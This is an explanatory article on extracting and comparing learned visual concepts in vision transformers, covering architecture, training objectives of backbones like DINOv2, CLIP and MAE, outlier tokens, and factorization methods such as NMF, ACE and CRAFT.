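# Extracting and comparing visual concepts in vision transformers

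## Vision transformers and the idea of a learned concept

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and updates all the vectors together through a stack of layers. One pretrained ViT can supply vectors for many tasks, such as classifying photographs, outlining objects or estimating depth. During training, the network learns visual patterns that nobody specified, such as a wheel, a stretch of fur or the edge of an object. These patterns are spread over millions of weights. Concept extraction is a family of methods for recovering them from the vectors in a form that a person can inspect. Researchers use it to find out what a model has learned and whether two models have learned the same things.

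### One image through the network

The vision transformer's design comes from language processing, where a transformer receives text as a sequence of vectors called tokens, one per word or piece of a word. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) fed image patches to an almost unmodified transformer. With enough training images (14 million to 300 million), the model matched or beat the best convolutional networks, an older kind of vision model that slides small filters across the image.

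DINOv2 is a vision transformer that Meta trained on unlabeled images. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from its base-size version in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. An image of height H and width W yields N = HW/P² square patches of side P. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image divided into 14 by 14 pixel patches has 16 patches along each side, or 256 in total. With three color channels, each patch is a list of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. The same learned matrix maps each patch's list to a vector of 768 numbers.

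This vector does not yet contain the patch's position in the image, so the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs for each place in the sequence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues numbered the places in sequence and saw no significant gain from schemes that encode rows and columns. Before training, the position embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn even that patch 17 lies directly below patch 1.

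A few tokens do not correspond to any patch. The [CLS] token (short for "class") starts as the same learned vector for every image and gathers information about the whole image. Register tokens, a later addition, also start as learned vectors and give the model extra space to store global information. The version of DINOv2 that Fel and colleagues studied has four registers, so it represents each image as 261 tokens (256 patch tokens, one [CLS] token and four registers), each with 768 coordinates.

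These tokens pass through 12 layers, and each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It computes three short vectors for every token, a query, a key and a value, by means of learned matrices. It then multiplies one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, converts the products into positive weights that sum to one, and averages the value vectors under those weights. Twelve such "heads" run side by side in each layer of the base model, and the block sums their contributions. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately: it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each of them, and compresses the result back to 768. Before each block a layer normalization, written LN, brings the vector to a standard scale. If h is the set of token vectors that enters a layer, the layer computes

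h′ = h + Attention(LN(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

and passes h″ to the next layer.

Each block adds its output to the token's running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, writes the vector after any layer as the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks so far. A 12-layer model makes 24 of these additions. The vector's width stays at 768 throughout, so the same extraction method can run at any depth.

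Attention spans the whole image from the first layer on, so a patch token soon contains information about more than its own patch. The token for a scrap of brown fur can come to encode that the fur belongs to a dog. Each token still keeps its place in the 16 × 16 grid, so researchers can display a concept as a map over the image.

The model normalizes the tokens once more after the last layer. In the original design, a small classifier then takes only the [CLS] token as input and outputs class scores. DINOv2 was trained without labels, so it has no built-in list of classes, and users attach their own readouts to the tokens they need.

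### Stacking activations into a matrix

A token's activation is its vector at a chosen point in the network. At one layer, one image gives a table of 261 rows and 768 columns. Fel and colleagues stack the tables from many images into a single matrix A. For n images with t tokens each and d coordinates per token, A has n × t rows and d columns, so a thousand images give 261,000 rows of 768 numbers.

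Each token is a separate sample in the stack. A row of A does not record which image or position it came from, so researchers keep a separate index to trace each row back to its patch. The same stacking works for other kinds of network. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) describes how ICE, a 2021 method, stacked the activations of a convolutional network with one row per image location.

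Researchers choose which tokens to include in A. If they keep every token, about 98 percent of the rows come from patch tokens and one in 261 comes from the [CLS] token. Keeping every token from the 1.4 million ImageNet photographs that Fel and colleagues used would give A some 365 million rows. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) kept only two randomly sampled tokens per image to keep the stored activations manageable. Most extraction methods then approximate A as a product ZD, where the rows of D are concept vectors and Z records how strongly each concept is present in each token.

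### Why single neurons make poor units

Each column of A holds the values of one neuron, here meaning one coordinate of the activation. A researcher can look for what the image regions with the highest values have in common, but often they have nothing in common. A neuron that responds to unrelated things is called polysemantic. Bağcı and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest mention of polysemanticity in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. Neuroscientists call it "mixed selectivity".

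Bağcı and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning the inputs that most strongly activate each unit are at the last layer of DINOv2, using a model's internal representation to score similarity. The neurons scored 36.2. They also tested seven kinds of sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Five scored between about 48 and 57, and the other two scored about 19 and 23, so learned directions usually score higher than neurons on this measure, but not always. The team's own method, which splits each neuron into subunits that add up exactly to the original value, scored highest at 64.9. This is some evidence against dismissing neurons altogether, though it comes from the researchers who developed the method.

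There are two different explanations for polysemantic neurons. The simpler one is that features (properties of the input, such as "contains a dog") may not line up with the coordinate axes. Inside an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the individual axes a meaning. Barez and colleagues point out that no such operation singles out the axes of the residual stream. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and leave the computation unchanged. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, a network that stores two features on two neurons, one each. If the space is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The two feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost, so each feature can still be read separately along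 its own direction.

The other explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further feature has to overlap with others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks trained on synthetic data, such as one with five features and two dimensions. These networks store the additional features when features are sparse, meaning each one is absent from most inputs.

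An example with three features in a plane shows why sparsity matters. Shi and colleagues place the three feature directions 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative readings to zero then recovers the features exactly. But if all three features are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel, and the result is identical to an empty input.

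The error this causes depends on how often features occur together. Shi and colleagues calculate it for two features on a single axis, one stored as +1 and the other as −1, each present independently with probability p. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second makes errors only when both occur. It recovers a share R² = 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 0.89 when each feature appears in a tenth of inputs and 0.99 when each appears in a hundredth. A purely linear decoder recovers at most 0.5, however rare the features are. A network can therefore hold information that a linear decoder largely fails to recover.

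Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large models a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise even when a model has enough neurons for every feature. Extraction methods can also find interpretable directions where there is no superposition, so their success does not prove it either.

Either explanation justifies searching for directions in the activation space rather than studying individual neurons, but the two differ in how many directions to expect. If the features are merely rotated, 768 directions are enough for DINOv2's base model. If they are in superposition, there may be far more. Fel and colleagues took superposition as a working assumption and searched for 32,000.

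### What counts as a concept

The word "concept" has no single definition in this literature. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is identifiable across different contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Kůr and colleagues define it as a function that assigns each image a number between 0 and 1 for the degree to which the concept is present. In work on vision transformers, a concept usually means a recurring visual pattern that an extraction method represents as a unit of the activation space, usually a direction. Some of these patterns are familiar objects or textures, but others are harder to name. For example, Fel and colleagues found concepts that are active everywhere in an image except on a particular object, and that the network uses to classify images.

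In practice, "concept" refers to both a direction in the network's activations and the name a person gives it. The name, such as "stripes", is a guess based on images in which the direction is active, and it can be wrong.

Concept methods were developed partly in reaction to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a model's output. A typical saliency map shows the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel, so a small change to a bright pixel would alter the score a good deal. If the bright area falls on a zebra's flank, the classifier may be relying on the stripes, the black-and-white coloring or the outline of the body, and the map is the same in each case. The map shows which pixels matter but not what the model detected in them. A concept gives information about both, because its strength at each patch token forms a map, and the other images in which it is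 active give a clue to its content.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) also objected, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, that each saliency map covers a single picture, so a person who wants to know how much ears matter to the class "cat" has to go through the maps one by one and judge by eye. They also cited experiments in which networks with random weights produced saliency maps similar to those of trained networks. This is a problem for a method meant to explain what a network learned in training.

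Their alternative was the concept activation vector, or CAV. An analyst picks a concept, such as stripes, and collects a set of images that show it and a set of random images. About 30 images of the concept were enough in some of their experiments. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped examples.

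To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", Kim and colleagues take a photograph of a zebra and compute how the zebra score changes when the activation moves a tiny step along the CAV. This is a directional derivative, the inner product of the score's gradient with the CAV. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the fraction of zebra photographs for which this derivative is positive.

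A classifier will find some boundary between almost any two sets of images, so even a randomly chosen set yields a CAV. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and accepted a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. On two convolutional networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, the concepts that passed included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

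A CAV can still capture more than its label suggests. When Kim and colleagues trained one on pictures of CEOs and used it to rank photographs of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs wore suits and ties. Barez and colleagues caution that CAVs generally provide no causal evidence about a concept's role in a model's computation, because activations can contain information that the model never uses. The directional derivative shows somewhat more than a concept's presence, since it measures an effect on the class score. However, it measures this effect only for a very small step, and along a direction that may mix the concept with whatever else the example pictures had in common.

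The more basic limit is that an analyst has to think of a concept before testing for it, so a set of CAVs misses any pattern that no one thought to test. Discovery methods instead take the matrix A without any labels and return a set of directions, which people then name by looking at the images. Because the directions jointly have to reconstruct the activations, discovery also gives an estimate of how much the concepts leave out, which a single CAV cannot do.

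Research on discovered concepts addresses three main questions. How can a method turn A into directions that correspond to recurring patterns? How can one tell which directions match between two sets that come from different layers or models and have unrelated coordinates? And how can an experimenter test whether a direction represents what the images that activate it most suggest, and whether the network's output depends on it?

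## How the backbones are trained

A concept method can only recover patterns that the backbone, the pretrained vision model under study, has learned to represent. What the backbone learns depends on its training images and its loss, the number that training minimizes. Concept studies mostly use backbones that learn from class labels, captions, several views of one image, or missing pixels. These kinds of training also differ in which tokens the loss acts on, which affects what a researcher can expect to find in the patch tokens.

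### Class labels

A supervised vision transformer trains on photographs that people have labeled. A classifier multiplies the final [CLS] vector by a learned matrix to get one score per class. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which gives probabilities. If p_y is the probability of the correct class y, the loss for that image is

L = −log p_y

An image adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives its correct class a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. The loss has no term for individual patches.

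The usual training sets are ImageNet-1k, with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-21k, with about 14 million in about 21,000 classes. Many released models were trained first on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet-1k.

### Captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trained on 400 million images from the web together with their captions. An image network and a text network each turn their input into a single vector of length one. In a batch of n image-caption pairs, let s_ij be the inner product of image i's vector and caption j's vector. The loss is

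L = −(1/2n) Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ) + log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ji/τ) ) ]

The first term is small when image i matches its own caption better than it matches the other captions in the batch. The second term is small when caption i matches its own image better than it matches the other images. The learned temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in s affect the loss.

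Google's SigLIP replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which it applies to each pair separately:

L = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_j log σ( y_ij (t·s_ij + b) )

Here y_ij is 1 if image i and caption j belong together and −1 if they do not, and t and b are learned numbers. In a batch of four pairs, CLIP's loss involves eight choices among four options, one to match each image to a caption and one to match each caption to an image. SigLIP's loss involves 16 separate yes-or-no decisions, four of which should be yes. Because no term in SigLIP's loss needs a sum over the whole batch, large batches are easier to spread over many machines.

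Both losses act on one vector per image. CLIP takes this vector from the [CLS] token. SigLIP has no [CLS] token, so it computes a weighted average of the final patch tokens, with weights from an extra attention block. To account for this difference, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) removed the [CLS] token from the two other backbones they compared with SigLIP in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*.

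SigLIP 2 keeps the sigmoid loss and adds others. A text decoder learns to write captions and to locate the regions they describe. Late in training, the model also learns to predict the features of hidden patches, a technique DINOv2 also uses. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 therefore train their patch tokens quite differently.

### Several views of one image

DINO, a method from Meta, uses no labels or captions. It trains two copies of the same network, a student and a teacher. The teacher receives two large crops of an image, and the student receives these as well as several small ones. Each network converts its [CLS] vector into probabilities over 65,536 categories that have no predefined meaning. If q is the teacher's output for one crop and p is the student's output for a different crop of the same image, the loss is

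L = −Σ_k q_k log p_k

This is the same kind of loss as in supervised training, but with the teacher's output in place of the label. The loss updates only the student, and the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Researchers call this self-distillation. The two networks could reduce the loss to zero by producing the same output for every image, so DINO adjusts the teacher's outputs to prevent any one category from dominating and the probabilities from becoming uniform. The first DINO models trained on ImageNet-1k without its labels.

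DINOv2 adds a loss on patches. The student receives an image in which a learned placeholder vector replaces some of the patches, while the teacher receives the whole image. For each hidden patch i, the student's output at that position has to match the teacher's output there:

L_patch = −(1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} Σ_k q_ik log p_ik

where M is the set of hidden patches. To reduce this loss, the student has to infer from the surroundings what belongs at each hidden place. The targets are the teacher's features rather than pixels, so the exact position of each blade of grass matters little.

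To make the models released with *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) assembled a curated training set of 142 million images from diverse sources, trained a model with a billion parameters, and then trained smaller models to imitate it. The base-size model that Fel and colleagues studied is one of these smaller models, so it was trained to produce patch tokens that match those of the larger model.

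DINOv3 scales this up to about 1.7 billion images and a model with seven billion parameters, again with smaller models that imitate it. During long training runs, the patch features became less useful for tasks such as segmentation even as the [CLS] token improved. Meta's remedy was a loss on the similarities between patches. If the rows of X are the student's patch vectors, scaled to length one, and the rows of X_G are those of an earlier, better-behaved version of the model, the added loss is

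L_Gram = ‖XXᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

The entries of XXᵀ are the inner products between pairs of patch vectors. These vectors can change during training as long as patches that were similar stay similar.

### Missing pixels

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in pixels. At 224 by 224 pixels and a patch size of 16, an image has 196 patches, and MAE hides 75 percent of them, or 147. The vision transformer processes only the 49 visible patches. A small decoder then takes their vectors, along with placeholders for the hidden patches, and predicts the hidden pixels. The loss is the mean squared error over the hidden patches:

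L = (1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} ‖x̂_i − x_i‖²

where x_i holds the 768 color values of patch i, x̂_i is the prediction, and the error is usually also averaged over the 768 values. Once pretraining ends, users discard the decoder. MAE's standard training set is ImageNet-1k without labels. The network has a [CLS] token, but no term of the loss refers to it, so it becomes a useful summary of the image only if someone later trains it on a task.

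### What reaches the patch tokens

In the original supervised design, CLIP and the first DINO, the loss depends only on the [CLS] token after the last layer. The [CLS] token takes in information from the patch tokens in the last attention block, so the patch vectors entering that block affect the loss. The patch vectors leaving it do not. They come from weights tuned for the [CLS] token, and training doesn't reward the network for making them informative.

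*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) uses this order of events in DINOv3. It changes what the final [CLS] token represents by editing the patch tokens that enter the last layer, which then passes the change to [CLS].

How the loss uses patch tokens affects what we should expect them to encode. DINOv2's patch-level loss compares outputs position by position, so each patch token has to represent the image content at its own position. SigLIP is an intermediate case because its loss depends on the final patch tokens, but only through their weighted average. Information about one object may therefore sit in tokens elsewhere in the image without increasing the loss. MAE's patch tokens have to support the prediction of nearby pixels, which favors color and texture over object identity. A researcher who extracts concepts from the final patch tokens of all these models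 is therefore comparing vectors that were trained for different purposes.

Patch tokens can be well organized even when they are trained only indirectly. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that both DINO and DINOv2 produce feature maps that follow the outlines of objects, although the first DINO has no patch loss. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives another reason not to overstate the effect of the training objective. It labeled 6,600 features by hand across all layers of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and found a similar progression in all three, from colors and lines in early layers to objects in later ones. However, categories as broad as "texture" or "object" could hide many differences between individual concepts.

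### Outlier tokens and registers

Some patch tokens do not describe their patch at all. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that a few patch tokens develop vectors much longer than the rest, mainly in background areas with little detail, such as plain sky. These are called high-norm or outlier tokens, because a vector's norm is its length. They make up about 2 percent of the patch tokens in DINOv2, or roughly five in an image of 256 patches, and researchers first noticed them in its largest versions. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), which summarizes the original experiments, lists the supervised model DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, among the other affected models, so the problem is not limited to one training objective.

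Darcet and colleagues tested what these tokens contain by training simple readouts on single tokens. Outlier tokens were worse than ordinary ones for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch, but better for classifying the whole image. The outliers also tended to appear at patches that closely resembled their neighbors from the start. The network probably overwrites the vectors of these redundant patches, which loses little information, and uses them to store information about the whole image.

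Registers provide that space separately, and their outputs are not used in the training loss. Darcet and colleagues reported that models trained with registers no longer had outliers among their patch tokens. These models also had smoother attention and feature maps and did better on tasks that need a prediction for every patch. However, a model has to be trained with registers from the beginning. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) presents an alternative for existing models, which identifies the neurons that create the high norms and edits their activations without any retraining.

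It is less clear that every model needs this treatment, partly because studies define outliers differently. Darcet and colleagues counted tokens with a norm above 150 in the giant version of DINOv2, a cutoff that only suits models with norms of that scale. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), a reassessment across architectures, instead counts the tokens with the highest 2 percent of norms. That rule can be applied to any model, but it labels 2 percent of tokens as outliers even when no token stands apart from the rest.

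Outliers matter for concept extraction because most methods minimize squared error. Suppose 2 percent of the tokens are five times as long as the others. Each has 25 times the squared length of an ordinary token, so together they make up about a third of the total squared length. A dictionary fitted to these activations will use part of its capacity on a small group of tokens that have little to do with their patches. On a map of the image, the resulting concepts would appear as isolated bright spots in areas such as empty sky. Extracting concepts after a layer normalization evens out the token lengths but doesn't remove the outliers' unusual directions.

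A model with registers still holds global information, but a researcher can tell which tokens hold it and decide whether to include them. Some concepts are active only on registers, as a later section describes.

### The checkpoints behind the main studies

A checkpoint is one released set of trained weights, and the name of a model family does not identify which checkpoint a study used. The table lists the vision transformers used in several concept studies, including *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025). A dash means that the study's description of its backbones omits that setting.

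| Study | Backbone | Model size | Patch size (pixels) | Input (pixels) | Pretraining data | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 with registers | base | 14 | 224 | 142 million curated images | none |
| Thasarathan and colleagues | DINOv2 | up to 768 wide | 14, resampled to match 16 | – | 142 million curated images | none |
| Thasarathan and colleagues | SigLIP | up to 768 wide | 16 | – | web images with captions | none |
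| Thasarathan and colleagues | supervised ViT | up to 768 wide | 16 | – | ImageNet with labels | – |
| Kondapaneni and colleagues | supervised ViT | small and large | 16 | 224 | ImageNet-21k with labels | ImageNet-1k |
| Kondapaneni and colleagues | DINO | base | 16 | 224 | ImageNet-1k without labels | NABirds |
| Kondapaneni and colleagues | MAE | base | 16 | 224 | ImageNet-1k without labels | NABirds |
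| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | supervised ViT | base | 16 | – | – | – |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | DINOv2 with registers | base | 14 | – | 142 million curated images | none |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | CLIP | base | 16 | – | 400 million images with captions | none |
| Gu and colleagues | DINOv3 | large | 16 | 256 | about 1.7 billion images | none |
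| Gu and colleagues | SigLIP 2 | large | 16 | 256 | web images with captions | none |

At 224 pixels, a patch size of 16 gives 196 patches instead of DINOv2's 256, so the smallest region a concept can mark differs between models.

Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) can change what a token represents. Kondapaneni and colleagues extracted concepts from the [CLS] token of an MAE model fine-tuned on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs labeled by species. MAE pretraining alone gives this token no direct objective, but after fine-tuning it summarizes the image for telling birds apart.

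### Why the objective alone cannot take the credit

If a concept appears in DINOv2 but not in a supervised ViT, the cause could be self-distillation or one of the many other ways in which the two checkpoints usually differ. DINOv2 was trained on a different and larger set of images and cuts them into smaller patches, and its smaller versions learned by imitating a much larger model. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute DINOv2's concepts for perspective and depth to its training objectives. This is plausible, but their comparison does not rule out the training images as the cause.

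Training data can change a network's concepts even when the architecture and the kind of loss stay fixed. Kondapaneni and colleagues showed this by training ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on labeled bird photographs. Retraining with a different random seed produced very similar concepts. Leaving out 169 classes of waterbirds changed only slightly more concepts than changing the seed did, but adding photographs of cars changed many more. Pretraining on ImageNet changed the most.

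The comparison of DINO with MAE holds more constant than most. The two models have the same size, patch size and resolution. Both were trained on the same images without labels, and both reached 71.2 percent accuracy on NABirds after fine-tuning. The average similarity between them was about 0.80, where 1 means that one model's activations predict the other's concepts perfectly. Two DINO models fine-tuned with different seeds scored about 0.89, so the pretraining method affected the concepts more than the fine-tuning seed did.

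This comparison still does not isolate the effect of the pretraining objective, because both DINO models started from the same pretrained weights. Two separate DINO pretraining runs might differ more than these two models do (0.89), perhaps as much as DINO differs from MAE. Fine-tuning on the same bird labels may also have made the models more similar, hiding some of their original difference.

A controlled comparison would train every model from scratch on the same images, with the same architecture, patch size and resolution. Including supervised and caption-based training would require both a label and a caption for every image. No model could learn by imitating a larger one. Each objective would need several pretraining runs with different seeds, so that researchers could compare the differences between objectives with the differences between seeds. They would then need to extract concepts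 from the same layer and the same kind of token in every model, using the same method and without fine-tuning.

Training MAE and DINO on equal numbers of images would still not give them equal amounts of computation, because MAE processes a quarter of the patches in each image while DINO processes many crops of it. DINO's objective also depends on cropping, so removing it to match MAE would change the method under study. Researchers would have to choose what to hold equal, such as images or computation, and could repeat the comparison under another choice to see whether the same concepts still differ.

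## Concepts from clustering and matrix factorization

Before sparse autoencoders, researchers discovered concepts mainly by clustering activations or by factorizing the activation matrix A. Both approaches look for a dictionary D with k rows, one per concept, and a matrix of codes Z that together reproduce A as closely as possible:

minimize ‖A − ZD‖² over Z and D

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each token's activation becomes a sum of atoms, with the token's codes as weights.

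Without further conditions, this problem has infinitely many equally good solutions. For any invertible k × k matrix M, replacing Z with ZM and D with M⁻¹D changes every atom but leaves the product ZD the same. A constraint on Z or D narrows the choice. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main concept methods solve this one problem under different constraints:

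- K-means clustering allows a single 1 in each row of Z and zeros elsewhere. Each token belongs to one cluster, and the atoms are the cluster averages.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires atoms of length one that are perpendicular to each other, so DDᵀ = I.
- Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every entry of Z and D to be zero or positive.

Sparse autoencoders are a further case, in which a small network computes Z and only a few entries per row are nonzero.

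### An example with three tokens

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, the first for stripes and the second for grass. Three tokens have the activations (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3), so the third token contains both concepts.

NMF with two atoms recovers the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the codes are the activations themselves. Because the codes are nonnegative, every reconstruction lies in the wedge between the two atoms. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) calls this region a concept cone. No other pair of directions fits exactly, because the wedge must contain both (2, 0) and (0, 3), and nonnegative atoms must lie on or between the axes.

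K-means with two clusters has to group the third token with one of the others. Grouping it with the grass token gives the smallest error, with centers at (2, 0) and (1, 3). The third token then gets the same code as the grass token, which has no stripes.

PCA usually subtracts the mean activation first. Without that step, its atoms are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, which here has rows (8, 6) and (6, 18). The atoms are about (0.42, 0.91) and (0.91, −0.42). Together they reconstruct all three tokens perfectly, but each mixes stripes with grass. The grass token also gets a code of about −1.27 on the second atom, and a negative amount of a visual pattern is hard to interpret.

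| Method | Atoms | Code of (2, 3) | Mean L0 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | (2, 0), (1, 3) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.77 |
| PCA, uncentered | (0.42, 0.91), (0.91, −0.42) | (3.57, 0.54) | 2 | 1 |
| NMF | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 3) | 1.33 | 1 |

NMF succeeds here because each concept appears alone in some token. If the tokens were (2, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 3), the axes would still fit them exactly, but so would the atoms (2, 1) and (1, 3), with codes of 0.6 and 0.8 for the last token. Both dictionaries would have zero reconstruction error, so we could not use the error to tell which one is right.

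### Reconstruction and sparsity

The last two columns of the table are the standard measures of a factorization. R² is the share of the variance of the activations that the reconstruction captures:

R² = 1 − ‖A − ZD‖² / ‖A − Ā‖²

where every row of Ā is the mean activation. It equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than replacing every token with the mean. In the example, K-means has a squared error of 2 and the variance term is 8.67, so R² is 0.77. Dividing by the total squared length of the activations, 26, would give 0.92 for the same result. R² values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same denominator.

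L0 is the number of nonzero entries in a token's code, and researchers usually report its average over tokens. A low L0 means a person has few concepts to consider for each token. For a given dictionary, allowing more nonzero entries can improve the best possible reconstruction but never worsen it, so there is a tradeoff between using few concepts and reconstructing the token accurately. K-means fixes L0 at 1, while PCA normally uses every atom for every token. NMF falls in between because its atoms cannot cancel each other out, so an atom that does not fit a token tends to get an entry of zero.

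Concepts with a high R² can still be hard for people to interpret. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduced ICE, a method for convolutional networks, in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Later papers often list ICE as the PCA method, but Zhang and colleagues tried K-means, PCA and NMF and recommended NMF. PCA preserved the classifier's predictions best. To test readability, they showed people an image with one concept highlighted and asked which of five sets of example images matched it. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, people chose correctly 74 percent of the time for NMF, 66 percent for K-means and 38 percent for PCA, compared with 20 percent for guessing. NMF's advantage over PCA held on all three model and dataset combinations, but its advantage over K-means was statistically significant on only one. With the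 ImageNet model, people were about as confident in their answers for PCA concepts as for NMF concepts, despite being much less accurate. With a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on bird photographs, they were clearly less confident about the PCA concepts.

PCA can also miss a concept that every image shares. Fel and colleagues point out in *A Holistic Approach* that the dog's head may contribute little to the variance in a set of dog photographs because it is always there. K-means groups points by position rather than direction, so it can put a weak and a strong instance of the same concept in separate clusters, as Zhang and colleagues illustrate.

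### Activations with negative entries

Many convolutional networks apply a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, so their activations suit NMF. The residual stream of a vision transformer has no such step, and it contains both positive and negative entries. A product of nonnegative matrices has no negative entries, so NMF can at best reconstruct a negative entry as zero. If grass pointed in the negative direction, the three tokens would be (2, 0), (0, −3) and (2, −3), and NMF would lose the grass concept.

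One workaround, used in the comparison experiments in *SCoCCA* (2026), is to subtract the smallest entry of the matrix from every entry before running NMF. This satisfies the constraint, but it adds the same constant vector to every token, so the atoms have to account for that offset as well as for the concepts. A single extreme value determines the size of the offset.

Semi-NMF keeps the codes nonnegative but lets the atoms have any sign. In the example, it can use the atoms (1, 0) and (0, −1) with the original codes. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) derives it by relaxing K-means so that each row of Z may contain any nonnegative numbers instead of a single 1. The algorithm starts from a K-means solution and alternates two steps. With Z fixed, ordinary least squares gives the best dictionary, D = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀA. With D fixed, the algorithm multiplies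 each code by a nonnegative factor, which keeps the codes nonnegative and never increases the error.

This freedom allows more solutions. For the original tokens (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3), NMF had only one exact solution. Semi-NMF also allows the pair (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1), or any other pair whose wedge contains the tokens.

Convex NMF removes the wider wedges by requiring each atom to be a weighted average of activations. In symbols, D = WA, where the entries of W are nonnegative and each row sums to one. In the example, the atoms must be the stripes token and the grass token. This requirement is a drawback when no token contains a concept alone. For the tokens (2, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 3), convex NMF can reach zero error only with (2, 1) and (1, 3) as atoms, even if the network's real concepts lie along the axes.

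Ding and colleagues compared reconstruction errors on a matrix of seven data points with mixed signs. Semi-NMF's error was almost exactly that of the best possible two-atom reconstruction (0.2794 for both), and convex NMF's was somewhat higher at 0.3088. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) applies semi-NMF to transformer representations because they contain negative values, and adds a penalty that makes the codes sparser.

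### From ACE to CRAFT

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations), introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), was the earliest of these methods to find visual concepts automatically. The researchers took 50 images of one class and cut each into segments at three levels of detail. They resized the segments, passed them through a convolutional network and clustered the activations with K-means. After removing outliers, they ranked the clusters by TCAV score. For the class "basketball", the top concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers checked 50 training images of that class and found jerseys in 48.

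CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization) replaced the segments with rectangular crops and the clusters with NMF. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, presented the method at a computer vision conference in 2023. It explains one class at a time:

1. The analyst collects images that the model assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong. Keeping only correct predictions could hide the model's biases.
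2. The analyst takes crops from each image and enlarges them to the model's full input size. ACE fills the area around an irregular segment with a fixed value, which can distort the activations. Rectangular crops need no filling, and many models have already encountered crops in training.
3. The network processes each crop separately. In a convolutional network, averaging the activations over all positions gives one row of A per crop.
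4. NMF factorizes A. The crops with the highest codes for an atom show what the concept might be.
5. A sensitivity analysis estimates how much each concept affects the class score.

For the last step, CRAFT multiplies the codes of each concept i by a random number M_i between 0 and 1, reconstructs the activations from the altered codes, and runs the rest of the network. If Y is the resulting class score, the importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

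S_i = E[ Var(Y | all M_j with j ≠ i) ] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every other multiplier is fixed. If the score were 3M₁ + M₂, the first concept would have an index of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Unlike a TCAV score, which measures the effect of a tiny step, this index covers changes up to the complete removal of the concept and includes interactions between concepts.

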